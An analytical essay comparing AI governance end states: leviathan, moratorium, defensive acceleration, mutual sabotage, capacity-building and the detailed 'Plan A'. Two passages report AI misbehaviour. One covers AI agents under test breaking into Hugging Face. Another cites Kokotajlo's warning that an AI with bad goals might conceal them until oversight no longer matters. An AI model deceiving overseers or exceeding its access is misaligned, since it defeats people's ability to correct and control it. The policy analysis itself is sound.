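This compares the leviathan's failure rate, *p*, with the moratorium's success rate, *m*. The simple comparison is between the two success rates, 1 − *p* and *m*. If *p* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.3, the leviathan isn't worth it by the rule, even though it succeeds 60% of the time and the moratorium only 30%. The rule can also err in the other direction. If *p* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.7, it gives no reason to reject a leviathan that succeeds 40% of the time, although a moratorium would succeed 70% of the time.

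Even the corrected version treats the choice as final, but people could try a moratorium first and build TAI only if it failed. Their total chance of success would then be *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of bad goals at that later point. With the first set of numbers and *q* still at 0.4, this is 72%, which is better than going straight to a leviathan. But a moratorium might collapse into a hurried race, and if that raised *q* to 0.7, the total would be only 51%, which is worse. The two options are equal when *q* is about 0.57. Someone who expects researchers to use the delay well will therefore favour a moratorium even if it probably won't last.

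These figures rest on generous assumptions: that every TAI system with good goals is a success, that all successes are equally good, and that a failed moratorium does no harm beyond changing *q*. They also leave out the chance of a war along the way and how the people in charge would act. If *p* is 0.4 and the leviathan's controllers have only an even chance of using it well, its chance of success falls from 60% to 30%, no better than the moratorium alone.

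Katzke and Futerman later argued that a race would make all of this worse. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That would require its abilities to leap ahead before rivals could copy the work or interfere. A leap that fast would leave little time to develop methods of control, so the speed that makes winning attractive would also raise *p*. If the system did stay under control, the few people who controlled it would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

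Their alternative is mutual restraint, which they think states could accept out of self-interest. They model the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even far from perfect verification could be enough.

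That low threshold depends on valuing a solo win at only 2. If a government values it at 8, it needs to be more than one-third confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it values winning alone above 10, it will race whatever the rival does. So the argument works best on leaders who already believe that even a successful race would be disastrous for them. Katzke and Futerman say that political will is a bigger barrier than verification, and they concede in a footnote that better algorithms could make control harder. States would avoid the race if they built a leviathan together, but that would take much of the trust that a moratorium requires.

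### Defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration aims for a world where the defensive uses of advanced AI stay ahead of the offensive ones, which would not require anyone to hold a monopoly. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term in 2023, but the idea is rooted in *differential technological development*, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues took it up in 2022 and recommended influencing the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and speeding up safer substitutes and protective technologies.

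Katzke and Bullock think this end state could be secure if defence stayed ahead indefinitely. It would also keep options open, because people would postpone dangerous technologies only until they had adequate protection. But it would be difficult to reach, because private companies lead AI development and have no particular profit motive to build whatever protects the world best. Governments could respond by funding defensive research, rewarding companies that do it and banning some offensive technologies. But if that meant slowing offensive AI in every country, defensive acceleration would have the same coordination problem as a moratorium.

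It can also be hard to tell in advance which technologies are defensive. For example, an AI system that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them. Katzke and Bullock conclude that defensive acceleration is plausible but challenging, and may work better as a complement to another theory of victory, such as a moratorium, than on its own.

Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), are more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they point out that defence would have to work in every relevant domain, and that biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Threats of retaliation won't deter a suicidal terrorist, so defenders would have to block each kind of attack. If there were ten domains and defence had an independent 95% chance of holding in each, it would hold in all ten only about 60% of the time.

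Defence might also win eventually but lag at first. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can already attack critical computer networks but have not yet finished securing them. Recent events are consistent with this, though the evidence is thin. In December 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported mounting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A few weeks earlier, major outages had disrupted banking, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported that the outages had fuelled concern about AI-assisted attacks, but the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. A strategy that depends on defence staying ahead needs a better way to tell whether defence is ahead.

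A temporary moratorium could give defenders time to catch up in areas where they can eventually win, such as network security, which is a good reason to treat defensive acceleration as a complement to a moratorium. The moratorium would have to last longer in any area where attackers have a permanent advantage.

### A balance between rivals

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested another possibility, in which a few powers have advanced AI and avoid conflict because they get along or because each could destroy the others. The reader suspected that this might not be robust enough to count. Another commenter agreed, arguing that the powers would race towards greater intelligence and the balance would last only a few years. A balance that relied on the threat of mutual destruction would also fail Katzke and Bullock's standard, since they don't accept nuclear deterrence as existential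 security.

Barnett and Scher develop a stronger version, "Threat of Sabotage", which resembles the "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. Countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that goes too far, first by launching cyberattacks or corrupting models and, if necessary, by destroying data centres. This partly answers the second commenter, because the threats would keep every country's AI weak, so the balance would not have to survive a rapid rise in capabilities.

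The arrangement would also depend on countries being able to see what their rivals are doing and sabotage it before a secret project succeeds. Security at each project would need to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Repeated sabotage might stop working as each side repaired its weaknesses, and more efficient algorithms could make a dangerous project too small to detect. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could improve stability by allowing more monitoring and dismantling some data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. The arrangement would then look a lot like a moratorium. Without such limits, states that had stopped seeking military dominance might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

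Barnett and Scher rate this scenario and three others for four kinds of risk. Their "halt" is a moratorium, and their "US national project" is close to a leviathan built by the first country to succeed. In the "light-touch" scenario, private companies keep developing AI with little government interference. Defensive acceleration is one hope for making that safe.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
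|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The two people who made these ratings favour a halt, and they assume it works, which would be hard to achieve. Even so, they give it only a middling score for lock-in, which Katzke and Bullock considered an area where the moratorium was strong. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse the powers their agreement requires, such as tracking researchers and centralising AI infrastructure. They still think this is less dangerous than letting a private company build superintelligence with little public oversight.

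## The case for working without a chosen end state, and the evidence since

All of these end states are hard to reach, and any of them could go badly wrong. Someone could reasonably conclude that it is too early to choose one, and that governments should prepare for several possible futures instead. Winter and Bullock (2026) make a detailed case for this in *Radical Optionality*. (Charlie Bullock is not the Justin Bullock who wrote the Convergence Analysis essay with Katzke.) *Radical Optionality* doesn't mention that essay, but its approach is the natural alternative to the essay's.

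### Build capacity now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock make four assumptions. They think TAI could plausibly arrive within ten years. They think nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how society should manage them. They expect that a technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight. They also think it takes years to build institutions that can provide this oversight, so governments need to start before TAI arrives.

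Detailed rules written today would have to rely on predictions, and Winter and Bullock think governments predict technology very badly. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. SB 1047, a 2024 California AI bill that never became law, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base version. An error in an American statute could also take years to correct, since only 27 bills became federal law in 2023.

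They therefore want governments to build capacity now and regulate when the need is clear. AI companies would report their safety tests and security measures to the government. The government would also evaluate models itself, protect whistleblowers, hire more experts and help companies guard against theft. The burden on companies could be small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would have had to send one email every few months.

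The "radical" part is how much money and political capital they would use. They think a measure is easily justified if it has a 5% chance of improving the transition to TAI and a 95% chance of achieving nothing. This is convincing for money. Using almost unlimited political capital is harder to defend, because Congress passes so few laws that it will probably not pass every useful AI bill.

Winter and Bullock also argue their policies are more realistic than the alternatives. California and New York have already passed transparency laws, while a treaty against frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future. So far they have been right about this, since the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has stalled in committee. They would oppose such a treaty anyway, but they say people who want one should support building capacity in the meantime.

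A stronger regulator might regulate too much, or a government might use its new powers against its opponents. Because of the second danger, Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company. They see much less danger in a government that is very good at testing AI models.

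A more serious problem is that the need for regulation might not become clear in time. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project. They recorded it in July 2026, the month when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rodriguez asked why companies could not just keep learning from such incidents. Kokotajlo replied that a capable AI system with bad goals might realise that it had them and hide them until it no longer needed to. In that case, a government that waited for clear evidence would get it too late.

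Winter and Bullock partly answer this by suggesting that governments could adopt "if-then" rules in advance, which would take effect only when a specified condition is met. But whoever writes such a rule has to decide beforehand which danger matters and what to do about it. A theory of victory requires some of the same work, and these rules look a lot like the conditional plans that Katzke and Justin Bullock expect.

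The two essays also agree on much of what to do now. Katzke and Justin Bullock favour work that supports several end states, and Winter and Charlie Bullock apply nearly the same test. Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that a better-prepared government would do better if the United States takes over AI development in a new Manhattan Project, as the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts. They argue that better preparation would also make that takeover easier to avoid for people who prefer Buterin's defensive acceleration.

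Winter and Bullock want to keep open the choices governments will have over the next several years, while the Convergence Analysis essay is about keeping open the choices humanity will have over centuries. These aims can conflict. A government that holds back from regulating keeps its own choices open, but a company might meanwhile build something that nobody can undo.

### Do today's decisions depend on the end state?

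If the same policies today would serve every plausible end state, people could delay choosing an end state with little harm. Delaney and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing nine "strategic visions" for the transition to powerful AI. They rated each vision on its feasibility and on how well it would deal with three dangers: a takeover by AI systems with bad goals, a war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. They then examined which policies would serve each vision.

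They found that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable in almost all of the visions, but a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in those that try to preserve an international balance of power. The ratings are subjective, but the contrast makes sense without them. Policymakers can mostly ignore the end state when deciding whether to improve security, but they need to consider it when deciding whether to restrict chip exports to China.

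Kokotajlo, whose group has published a detailed plan for an American agreement with China, wants whistleblower protections and more government expertise in AI, as Winter and Bullock do. So people with a specific end state in mind can agree on several first steps with people who refuse to pick one. But Kokotajlo also suggests limiting how companies use their computing power, for example by requiring them to use 80% of it to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Winter and Bullock would probably consider that premature.

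They disagree about secrecy too. Winter and Bullock want governments to help companies protect their *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their research secrets. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check whether the research was safe, and other companies and countries could catch up. Even cybersecurity therefore depends partly on the end state, because while almost everyone can support guarding the weights, hiding the research makes sense mainly for someone who wants one country or company to stay ahead.

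### Can a government change course later?

Choosing late is less risky if governments can easily switch from one strategy to another. Six months after the Convergence Analysis essay, its two authors examined this with Sammy Martin, another AI governance researcher. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compared three strategies that correspond closely to the essay's three end states:

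- *Cooperative development* uses regulation and partnerships with companies to get trustworthy AI systems working on defence before dangerous ones spread.
- *Strategic advantage* is a national race, in which the United States or a small alliance takes control of AI development and tries to win.
- A *global moratorium* slows or stops frontier development until people have better safeguards.

They ranked the strategies by how soon TAI arrives and how hard alignment is. "Easy" means that current methods are enough, and "very hard" means that researchers need fundamentally new methods or that the problem is impossible. In simplified form, their preferences are:

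| Alignment | TAI within 5 years | In 5–20 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | National race, or moratorium if TAI is extremely close | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | National race or moratorium | Cooperative development or national race | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

These rankings are based on judgement. Martin and his co-authors assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader has no prior preference among them, which they admit is unrealistic. Still, the table shows why a single plan is unlikely to suit every scenario. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins a race, because nobody can control the result. If researchers have several decades to work on the problem, they might find new methods without a ban.

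The strategies also differ in how easy they are to leave. A government pursuing cooperative development can move to a moratorium by gradually tightening its controls, or it can switch to a national race. A race is much harder to stop, because it provokes rivals and destroys the trust that an agreement would need. A government may be able to leave a moratorium for cooperative development, but if chips have kept improving during the ban, AI could then advance dangerously fast.

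This is good evidence for starting with cooperative development when one is unsure, and it supports Winter and Bullock's general approach. It does not help much if TAI is close, since Martin and colleagues think the pressure to race would then be too strong for cooperation. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, the choice is probably between a national race and a moratorium, and a government that starts the race may not be able to change strategy later.

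A reader on LessWrong thought the analysis undervalued a moratorium. The reader argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour one, because a catastrophe is so much worse than a delay. Martin agreed that a full treatment of uncertainty would probably favour a moratorium more heavily. But he warned that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, because the more careful developers might lose their lead, and with it the chance to build defences against a reckless rival's AI.

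Both of them can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of being easy and a 20% chance of being hard. Cooperative development carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy and an 80% risk if it is hard, which averages out at 20%. A moratorium that lasts carries a 10% risk either way, so it is safer overall, although cooperative development would be safer in the likelier case. But if a moratorium that collapses carries a 40% risk, cooperative development becomes safer overall once the chance of collapse exceeds one in three. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a moratorium would last, which is left out of the rankings because they are based on the assumption that every strategy is feasible.

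### Can anyone write a full plan?

Katzke and Justin Bullock only sketched their end states. In July 2026, after about a year of work, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a much more detailed one, "Plan A", in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

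Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In it, an American president proposes in the late 2020s that the US and China regulate AI jointly. China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither country has to trust the other. They take control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The planners estimate that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

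Both countries then let AI improve under a shared limit that they raise in step. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are safe, they give the systems final control over things like nuclear weapons. Human governments still make everyday policy, but the AI would refuse if a president tried to launch a nuclear attack for no good reason. Superintelligence is developed after this handover.

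The route to this end state resembles a moratorium with a rising limit, and the end state resembles an AI leviathan that several countries build together. Even with the slowdown, change would be faster than at any time in history. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone would receive a share of the proceeds.

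By the Convergence Analysis essay's criteria, Plan A's end state would be secure if the alignment work succeeded, but getting there would be very dangerous. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows the plan. He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend the plan because they think the alternatives are worse.

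Plan A is good at keeping options open until the handover. If the agreement collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres built under it, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one. They could also extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. But *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two, including the likelihood that the agreement would eventually break down, as nuclear treaties have. After the handover, people could find it very hard to take back control from the AI systems if they realised they had made a mistake.

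Most of the criticism concerns plausibility. Alexander admits that America "makes only good choices" in the scenario, although other countries behave more naturally. Semafor compared the scenario to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. A reader on the group's blog thought a government this worried about AI would be tempted to take over the AI companies, but could not find that possibility in the scenario. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that many of the necessary inspection systems do not exist yet, and expects Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain to demand a lot in return for their help.

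Another reader doubted that officials could slow research even if politicians wanted them to. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a way to make its AI "smoother" to use that also made it slightly smarter. American regulators, with 200 staff, would be busy with complaints about biased models and a data centre that was harming fish. By the time they understood the problem, other companies would have copied the method. The reader expected regulation of this kind to slow progress by no more than a factor of two. If that is right, someone who wants Plan A has a strong reason to start with the government hiring that Winter and Bullock recommend.

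Kokotajlo says the optimism is deliberate. He told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what his group recommends, and he told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is a reasonable defence of the goal but a weaker defence of the strategy, which also has to be plausible. Plan A probably does meet Katzke and Justin Bullock's standard for plausibility, which is fairly low.

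It also prescribes action in far more detail than their essay does. For instance, engineers don't have to wait for a president to propose a deal before they start building devices to verify what a data centre is doing.

Robustness is harder to judge. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier complained that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. The planners replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the opposite is true. They have been willing to consider alternatives. The scenario includes a "Plan S", in which the world stops AI development for longer, and a member of the AI Futures Project said in an online discussion that it might be better than Plan A. A reader there suggested destroying the factories that make advanced chips, so that a new race would take 10 to 20 years to start. The reply was that this might also be as good or better. But a secret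 project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage in a world that had given up advanced computing, whereas it would have little effect in a world full of powerful AI.

So people can write a full plan, but writing one did not settle which end state its authors should prefer. It did make the disagreement more precise, because critics could argue about hidden chips and the number of regulators, which would have been difficult with a one-paragraph description of a moratorium. Alexander hopes the plan will also serve as a minimum standard, so that people who hear a politician propose a data centre ban or weaker safety rules will ask whether the politician has a better long-term plan.

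### What happened to the plan from 2024

When Katzke and Justin Bullock published their essay, some people in AI safety already had a plan. *Have we already lost?*, a retrospective from April 2026, describes it in three steps. The first was to buy time, mainly by persuading AI companies to promise to pause if their models became too dangerous. Next, researchers would build AI systems that could make research two or three times faster, and find ways to control them. Finally, people would use those systems to find technical and political solutions for superintelligence.

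The first step has largely failed. Other companies made weaker promises than Anthropic's, many of which did not mention withdrawing a dangerous model, and Anthropic later loosened its own. AI also advanced quickly, which left less time for everything else, and the American government became openly hostile to "AI safety". Several ambitious research programmes, including attempts to understand models' inner workings in detail, did not produce the hoped-for breakthroughs.

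Other parts did better. Improvised methods for controlling AI systems had worked on more capable models than some people expected, though this judgement came before the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the government institutes that test AI models survived, and some grew. Their survival modestly supports Winter and Bullock, since public institutions lasted better than voluntary promises.

A better description of the end state might not have saved the plan. Companies weakened their promises because they were competing with one another, and agreeing on an end state would not have stopped that competition. But the retrospective also reports that the third step received the least effort, and that many people hoped to "wing it". That step most needed a theory of victory. Because the first step failed so early, nobody can tell how much neglecting the third would have mattered.

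The people who followed this plan also lost some flexibility, even though they never settled on an end state. By the retrospective's estimate, most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, worked at Anthropic by 2026. The author thought this might be the right bet if Anthropic could stay ahead and use its lead for safety, but regretted that the community had little independent existence left. One reader called that an exaggeration because many other safety organisations exist. Another said that the plan had belonged to one part of the field, and that others had worked to keep other plans viable.
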